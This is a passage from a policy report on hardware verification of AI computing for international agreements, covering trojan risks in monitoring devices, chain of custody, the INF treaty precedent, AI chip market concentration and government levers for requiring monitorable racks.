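The calculation assumes that the processors fail independently, but processors from different brands may have a lot in common. Levine notes that a leading supplier's circuit blocks can go into tens of billions of chips a year, and that attackers can tamper with design software. Three makers might all license the same block, use the same software and send their designs to TSMC. With a 2% chance of a flaw affecting all three processors, the chance of a wrong vote under the formula for shared flaws is 2.7%, nearly four times what it would be if they failed independently.

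Deliberate attacks weaken the result further, because an attacker who controls a shared foundry or design tool can make all three processors fail at once. To make the processors independent, the parties would need different foundries, design software and circuit blocks for each one. Older manufacturing processes would help, since foundries in many countries, including China, can run them. One processor could come from a Chinese foundry, one from an American foundry and one from a country that both sides accept.

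The voting rule affects the balance between the two fears. If all three processors had to agree, any one of them could block approval, as in the device that two rival blocs would build together. With a majority vote, no single processor can block or force approval. But the result still depends on the circuit that counts the votes and on the data the processors receive. If an altered sensor sends all three the same false reading, they will agree on the wrong answer.

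### Limits on what a device may send

Physical limits on what a device can send protect the operator's secrets even if the device contains an undetected trojan. The device could sign its reports without encrypting them, so the operator could read every report before passing it on but could not change it.

If 10,000 devices were each allowed to send one 1,000-byte report a day, trojans that filled every report with stolen data would need about 274 years to send out a 1 TB model. But an encryption key may be only 32 bytes long and would fit in one report. Reports therefore need a fixed format in which the device chooses as few of the numbers as possible.

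The operator also has to block other routes out of the building, such as radio signals or a hidden transmitter. Harack and colleagues warn that this is becoming harder as transmitters shrink. Blocking outside messages does not prevent sabotage by a trojan set to act on a certain date, because the device's own clock can trigger it.

Limits on transmission protect only the operator. They don't assure the verifier that the reports are true, and they make spot checks harder because the verifier can't ask a device for more data. The chips that analyse the evidence are usually too complex to scan fully, so Baker and colleagues suggest dividing control between the two sides. The verifier would supply, secure and run the chips in a separate facility. The operator would shield the facility against radio signals, control everything that left it and check people on their way out. Neither side would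 have to trust the other's chips. Someone might still bribe a guard, but the operator already takes that risk in its own data centres.

### Custody after the factory

Someone can tamper with a monitoring device while it is in transit or storage. The parties therefore need a chain of custody, a record of who had each device at every point from the factory to its destruction. Petrie and Aarne note that equipment added to accelerators after manufacture may need extra supply-chain security because it arrives separately.

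Identifying a device can be very simple. Harack and colleagues mention photographs of glitter glue, whose random pattern is hard to copy. An inspector could photograph the glue across a device's casing at the factory and compare the photograph with the glue on the device in the data centre. Cameras could watch the device once it is in place. Baker and colleagues would also have inspectors routinely examine a random sample of casings for signs of tampering.

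These measures are cheap and mostly reveal nothing about the operator's work. But they only protect a device after somebody seals it, so a chip that left the foundry with a trojan would arrive with its seal intact. Replacing failed devices is also a weak point. If one device in a hundred fails each year, a site with 10,000 devices will replace about two a week, and each replacement is a chance to install an altered one. The two sides could reduce the risk by keeping sealed spares in a jointly guarded store and taking some of those apart as well.

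### A precedent from nuclear arms control

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem with measuring equipment in the 1980s. Until then, according to Harack and colleagues, each side had verified nuclear arms agreements by its own means, such as satellites. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. It still allowed the Soviet Union to build the SS-25, a longer-range missile that resembled the banned SS-20. Satellite images could not show which of the two missiles was inside a closed canister.

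The United States built an X-ray scanner at the gate of the Soviet missile plant in Votkinsk so that American inspectors could check the missiles leaving it. Harack and colleagues credit this equipment with making the treaty a success, and say that its development began years before the two governments signed. The scanner raised the same two fears as a network tap. The Soviets had to be sure that it would not reveal too much about a permitted missile, and the Americans had to be sure that it would recognise a banned one.

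Governments needed long negotiations to agree on how nuclear arms inspections would work, partly because inspectors at a sensitive site may notice things they did not come to see. Baker and colleagues say that host-country representatives have continuously accompanied inspectors for decades. American and Soviet technical teams also jointly developed and tested ways to verify nuclear agreements during the Cold War.

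Petrie and Aarne say that people can apparently defeat some Cold War tamper-evident seals. They still think seals would be useful in a data centre, because tampering with a large share of the devices unnoticed would probably be difficult. As with sampling, this reassures a verifier looking for large violations more than an operator worried about one altered device.

The INF scanner was also much easier to trust than a modern chip would be. It was a large machine at a single gate, where both sides could watch it, and it was used to detect objects several metres long. A verifier that tapped every server would need thousands of devices at each large site, all containing circuits too small to see. A power meter for a whole building, or a gateway on a data centre's outside connections, is closer to the INF example. A site would need only a few, so both sides could guard them, take spares apart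 and replace any they doubted.

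## How competition in AI infrastructure affects verification

A power meter works much the same way regardless of who made the accelerators. Most other monitoring devices need a port, a cable or a technical description, and the companies that design the racks decide whether to provide them. Nvidia sells most of this equipment but now has serious competitors, and this competition makes some kinds of monitoring easier and others harder.

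### The market in late 2026

Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google, and the chips they are betting* (2026) reports estimates by the research institute Epoch AI that Nvidia supplied 62.5% of the computing power in chips shipped between April and June 2026, and Google 25.4%. These figures are rough because chip companies seldom publish exact sales. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* says its estimates for individual chips could typically be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. Epoch AI is most confident in its estimates for Nvidia and least confident in those for Amazon.

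Nvidia's share also depends on the measure. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT, reports that by mid-2026 Nvidia's Blackwell chips made up 50% of the peak computing power of all AI chips sold so far, but about 73% of the estimated capacity for agentic inference, in which a model works through long tasks. This work depends heavily on memory and on how fast chips exchange data, and Nvidia has improved both.

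Google and Amazon design accelerators for their own data centres and have begun selling them to other companies. Josh You estimates in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, with the combined computing power of 2 million Nvidia H100s, twice as much as in the previous quarter. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in July that its chip operation would bring in more than $25 billion a year as a separate business, according to Mint's *Nvidia's trillion-dollar chip market has friends and foes closing in*. AMD was also winning customers before Jensen Huang briefly resigned from Nvidia, and The Information's *AMD and Google Chip Away at Nvidia as Huang Exit Shakes Customers* predicted that his resignation would reinforce the trend.

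China is becoming a separate market. The Standard reports that Nvidia's revenue from Chinese data centres is near zero. Huawei and Cambricon sell accelerators there.

Epoch AI does not estimate market shares for NICs or switches, but Nvidia reported $20.4 billion in networking revenue for the nine months to October 2025 (the first three quarters of its 2026 financial year), out of $131.4 billion from data centres. Customers buy much of this equipment as part of a rack, such as the 72-GPU NVL72, which Epoch AI calls the "overwhelmingly popular" form of Blackwell. Server makers and cloud companies assemble some of these racks themselves, which gives them a chance to fit parts that Nvidia does not sell.

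### Open links and licensed links

Nvidia's competitors have published two standards for connecting AI hardware. UALink covers the fast links between accelerators, which NVLink provides in an Nvidia rack. Ultra Ethernet covers the wider network between servers. AMD, Meta and Microsoft are among the backers of both, and the first full specifications came out in April and June 2025.

Nvidia has opened NVLink in a more limited way through NVLink Fusion, a programme announced in May 2025 that lets other companies connect their own processors to Nvidia's links. In December 2025, Amazon said it would use the technology in a future version of Trainium, its AI accelerator.

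A published specification is much more useful to a verifier than a licence. Anyone can read the UALink specification and try to build a tap from it. A company that wanted to build a tap for NVLink would need Nvidia's agreement, and Nvidia could limit what the company told a foreign inspector. Even with a published specification, a tap might record data that the verifier can't read, because both open standards provide for encryption. A particular chip may also not behave as the specification says it should.

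### Does it help to have one dominant vendor?

If Epoch AI's estimates are right, a regulator with the cooperation of Nvidia and Google would cover 88% of the computing power shipped that quarter. With ten vendors of equal size, it would need nine agreements to cover 90%, and each company would have its own firmware, keys and counters. In November, Nvidia also showed how quickly a dominant company can act by making its tracking tool compulsory for a whole class of foreign customers.

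A regulator that depends on one company has little choice if that company refuses to cooperate or offers only its own verification tool. Nvidia is in a strong bargaining position. In August 2026, Mint reported that some of its biggest customers had been told to expect price rises of more than 15% on many servers containing its AI chips. A regulator in Brazil or Malaysia lacks the US government's power to compel Nvidia to cooperate.

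The evidence of concentration is stronger for chip manufacturing than for chip design. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) notes that a few factories make virtually all high-end AI chips, using memory and equipment from a handful of suppliers. Competition between designers has not changed this. Google and Nvidia are rivals, but TSMC makes chips for both. A verifier with access to the factories could count new accelerators without relying on the companies that designed them.

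A factory count doesn't show how chips are used, but it does show how many exist, and it would be hard to reconstruct later. Barnett considers tracking new production much easier than finding chips that companies have already sold. He thinks losing the ability to track production would be difficult to reverse, whereas governments could recover if monitoring inside data centres failed. A government that doubts today's monitoring devices therefore still has good reason to start recording factory output now.

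Buyers are concentrated too. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Each buys enough equipment to request changes that vendors would refuse a smaller customer. If a regulator persuaded these five companies to demand racks that accept an outside monitoring device, vendors would have a commercial reason to build them. However, the five companies also operate the equipment they buy, so the device would monitor their own work.

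### More suppliers, more devices to check

Competition in networking parts gives a verifier a place to install a device. Amazon uses its own network interface cards (NICs) in Nvidia racks, which shows that another company's card can work there. But Amazon's card is not independent of the operator, because Amazon both designs it and runs the data centre. A verifier would need a NIC whose design and firmware both sides had checked, and Amazon would have to agree to use it instead of its own.

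More suppliers also mean more designs to check. Suppose each monitoring NIC design has a 5% chance of a flaw that lets an operator hide work, and flaws in different designs are independent. The table shows the chance that an operator could exploit such flaws at a fifth of all sites and at more than half.

| Arrangement | Chance that a fifth of sites are open to cheating | Chance that more than half are |
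|---|---|---|
| The same design at every site | 5% | 5% |
| Five designs, each at a fifth of the sites | 23% | 0.1% |
| Two designs at every site, both watching the same traffic | 0.25% | 0.25% |

If sites used five different device designs, an operator who knew of a flaw in one could move hidden work to the sites that used it. Using several designs therefore helps against a violation that needs most of the world's computing power, but makes a smaller one easier. Monitoring the same traffic with two different devices works better in both cases, but it costs more and the verifier has to check both designs.

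The five suppliers could instead put the same jointly checked guarantee processor into their different cards. There would be less to check, but a flaw in the shared processor would again affect every site.

### When more of the work stays inside the rack

Vendors keep connecting more accelerators directly to each other because this makes large models run faster. Traffic on those connections does not pass through a NIC. A simple calculation shows how much computation an operator could run without the NICs detecting it.

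Take a rack of 72 accelerators that can each do 5 × 10<sup>15</sup> low-precision operations a second, roughly the rating of a Blackwell GPU. If they run at 40% of that speed for 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds, the rack performs:

72 × (5 × 10<sup>15</sup>) × 0.4 × (2.6 × 10<sup>6</sup>) ≈ 3.7 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations

As Ansari explains, the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The rack would need about 27 months to reach that total. A group of 1,024 such accelerators, the largest that the first UALink specification allows, could reach it in about eight weeks. An open standard could therefore also let a major training run bypass the NICs, although outsiders would at least know how the links worked.

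Optical parts are moving inside the chip package. Many network cables now plug into a small module that converts electrical signals to light, and an inspector could replace that module or connect a device beside it. In March 2025 Nvidia announced network switches with the optics built into the same package as the switch chip, which removes the module an inspector could use.

This still leaves at least one measuring point, because the fibre has to leave the package and an optical splitter can copy the light passing through it. If vendors replaced the copper links between accelerators with fibre, those links might become easier to tap. But a splitter weakens the signal, and a vendor could refuse to support a system that contained one. An inspector also couldn't reach the fibre if both ends were inside a sealed rack.

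A verifier could respond by monitoring the whole rack as one machine. Power meters and taps on the rack's external cables would still work, and a more integrated rack might have fewer external connections to monitor. The verifier would learn less about each accelerator, but a rule about large training runs may not require that detail.

### Two racks compared

Two racks might have equally powerful accelerators, but one has a replaceable network interface card (NIC) and published specifications for its internal links, while the other comes sealed from a single supplier that publishes no link specification.

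| What the verifier wants to know | Open rack | Sealed rack |
|---|---|---|
| How much power the rack uses, and with what rhythm | A meter on the supply | The same meter |
| How many accelerators it contains | An inspector opens the trays and counts them | The supplier's records or the chips' signed reports |
| How much data it exchanges with other racks | An independent NIC | Taps on the outside cables |
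| What that data contains | The NIC can read it, unless the accelerators encrypt it first | Taps can read it only with the encryption keys |
| What passes between the accelerators | Possibly a tap built to the published specification | The supplier's own counters |
| What is in the accelerators' memory | The NIC can ask for it, but the accelerator's firmware supplies the answer | The supplier's firmware |
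| Whether declared work gives the declared result | Re-running samples, probably on the same kind of chip | The same |

The sealed rack gives the operator fewer opportunities to cheat. In the open rack, the operator might disconnect the independent NIC or send data around it, so the verifier would need its own enclosure. An American regulator that trusted Nvidia might well prefer the sealed rack, but a Chinese inspector checking the same data centre would prefer the open one.

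The open rack mainly helps the verifier by giving it access to traffic and a physical count of the chips. It does little to reduce the verifier's dependence on the accelerator's vendor for reading memory or re-running work.

### Rivalry on speed and price

Vendors compete mainly on performance per dollar. A feature that slows a chip or adds to its price puts its maker at a disadvantage, unless customers want the feature or every competitor has to include it.

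Current prices give a rough idea of how much developers might spend on monitoring equipment. Epoch AI cites an estimate of $3.2 million to $3.5 million for an NVL72 server rack with the older of the two Blackwell generations. Petrie and Aarne think developers would normally accept an extra 1% to 2%, which is $32,000 to $70,000 a rack, or about $440 to $970 for each of the 72 NICs that connect the rack to the rest of the cluster. They put the limit at 5% under regulation, which is at least $160,000 a rack, and think developers might accept as much as 20% if senior leaders were committed to the idea.

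If monitoring also slowed the links between chips so that a cluster did 2% less work, the operator would need about 2% more racks to make up for it. This could be a particular problem for Nvidia, because fast links are a large part of its advantage in inference.

However, competition has also produced security features. Baker and colleagues point out that some on-chip protections are already common because they help protect customers from hackers. A bank, for example, may choose a cloud provider that can keep its data secret from the provider's own staff. But few customers would pay more for equipment that lets a regulator inspect their work, so competition alone is unlikely to produce features that only a verifier needs.

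If a country legally required every chip vendor to support verification, paying for it would no longer put a vendor at a disadvantage to domestic rivals. Foreign rivals could still avoid the cost, which is one reason a vendor might favor the same requirement in an international agreement.

### A company that designs, owns and uses its chips

Epoch AI estimates that Google held more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, mainly because of its own TPUs. Because Google is both the vendor and the operator of those chips, a verifier needs evidence from outside the company.

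Google's supply chain provides some evidence of how many TPUs it has. Google designs the architecture of its TPUs, but Broadcom handles the detailed physical design and orders the chips from TSMC. A verifier could compare the number of TPUs that Google declares with the number that Broadcom says it supplied. Outsiders without access to Broadcom's records can still make a rough check. Epoch AI, for example, estimates TPU volumes from Broadcom's public statements about its revenue, media reports, and production costs.

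An inspector using such an estimate could detect only a large lie. If the true figure for the third quarter could be up to a factor of 1.5 above or below 800,000, Google could declare 550,000 chips without contradicting the estimate. An inspector with Broadcom's delivery records could check the declaration much more accurately, provided Broadcom did not protect such a large customer.

Google's decision to sell TPUs could also help verifiers. ServerNews' *Google опережает ближайшего конкурента по продажам ИИ-ускорителей вдвое* (2026) reports that customers can rent TPUs in Google's cloud, buy them for their own data centres, or use them through a joint venture with the investment company Blackstone. A verifier could study the TPUs in other companies' buildings without Google's supervision, measure their speed and power use, and compare them with TPUs chosen at random from Google's data centres.

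The comparison wouldn't catch a change that Google had made to every TPU. To detect one, the verifier would have to examine the circuits or rely on measurements taken outside the chips. A meter on Google's power supply and a jointly checked gateway on its external connections would work much as they do at any other site, because neither requires Google's keys.

### Rival states with their own suppliers

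An agreement between the United States and China could soon cover American data centres that use American chips and Chinese data centres that use Chinese chips, with no chip vendor that both sides trust. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems for checks built into AI chips. Each side would face this problem when checking the other's data centres.

One advantage of the split is that a Chinese data centre without Nvidia equipment need not fear that Washington will order Nvidia to withhold updates or licences. Each government can also expect the other to demand the same access it does. If American inspectors demanded Huawei's circuit designs, Chinese inspectors would demand Nvidia's, so both governments would probably prefer devices that work outside the accelerator.

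An interlock is one candidate, and Petrie and Aarne say devices added after manufacture could be especially important in countries that cannot buy the newest Nvidia chips. The two sides would still need to know enough about each other's links to connect the device. Huawei said in September 2025 that it would publish the specification for UnifiedBus, the link in its largest AI systems, so it might be possible to connect an outside device to a Huawei rack sooner than to an Nvidia one.

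Re-running declared work is more awkward because American inspectors would need Huawei accelerators to reproduce a Chinese training run closely, and Chinese inspectors would need Nvidia accelerators to reproduce an American one. Neither country would have to export chips if each kept a jointly guarded test cluster at home, built from chips that the inspectors picked at random. But the inspectors would have to travel, and they would still be using chips from a vendor they distrusted. Their main protection against a backdoor would be power meters and other outside measurements.

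Counting chips also gets harder as manufacturing splits between countries. Inspectors at TSMC would see most of the world's leading accelerators, but they would miss any made in a Chinese factory. Ansari found that assessments of how far Chinese chipmaking lags differ widely. Public sales data can't replace inspections. If a country's stock were estimated at 1 million H100-equivalents, an error of up to a factor of 1.5 either way would put the true figure between about 670,000 and 1.5 million. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* gives separate estimates for the largest US cloud companies, but groups Chinese customers together.

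American export policy may be speeding up the division of AI infrastructure. Ansari cites a game-theoretic study by Yoon and colleagues in which overly strict controls encourage the rival to develop its own technology faster. Controls can therefore protect American vendors' lead for a time while reducing the share of the world's chips that an American regulator can monitor through those vendors.

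### What governments could change

Governments could use their own purchases to create a market for racks that are easier to monitor. A contract might require a replaceable network card, documented links and permission to install a jointly checked device. Five companies hold most AI computing power, so the requirement would have more effect if it also covered cloud services that governments rent. Reuters reported in November 2025 that China's government had told new state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips. This procurement rule reduces China's dependence on Nvidia but does not make the chips easier for anyone else to check. No government is known to have made third-party monitoring equipment a condition of buying AI hardware.

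A common interface would let one monitoring device work with several makes of accelerator. UALink and Ultra Ethernet, two standards written by industry groups, cover part of this interface by describing how data moves. A verification standard would also have to define a port for the device, a format for the chip's performance counters, and a way for the operator to release encryption keys under supervision. No government is known to have adopted an interface standard for AI verification.

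Export conditions are the only lever that the United States already uses heavily. In January 2026 the Commerce Department agreed to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 to China if an independent American laboratory had first confirmed each product's performance. This provided an outside check on the vendor's claim, but testing before export could not show how anyone used the chips afterwards. The department's November limits on shipments to Southeast Asia restrict who may receive chips, and the Chip Security Act was still a bill in early December.

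A government could offer access to more markets in return for better monitoring. Baker and colleagues suggest that if states could verify how buyers used exported chips, they might not need to ban sales to whole countries, and American companies could earn more. Nvidia would then have a strong reason to cooperate, since its sales to Chinese data centres are near zero. But Beijing would also have to accept the monitoring, and it has already questioned Nvidia about backdoors. It would be more likely to accept a device that both governments had checked than one that Nvidia supplied.

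Public money could pay for devices that vendors don't have much reason to develop. Britain's research agency ARIA has already commissioned the flexHEG reports. Baker and colleagues name government AI security institutes, philanthropists and DARPA, the US military's research agency, as possible funders of further work. They also recommend pilot projects with AI companies and contests in which specialists try to defeat the devices. Petrie and Aarne propose $10 million to $100 million for an independent development programme, which is about the price of three to 30 NVL72 racks.

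Existing government rules could create demand for these devices. The EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations depends on companies' own figures for how much computation they used. In April 2026, Ansari found that the EU, the United States and Britain all lacked an independent technical way to check such figures.

The timing of public funding matters because companies are building data centres now. Petrie and Aarne expected a construction boom between 2025 and 2030, so they wanted flexHEG systems ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for operators to install them during the boom. Devices that arrive later will have to fit racks designed without room for them.
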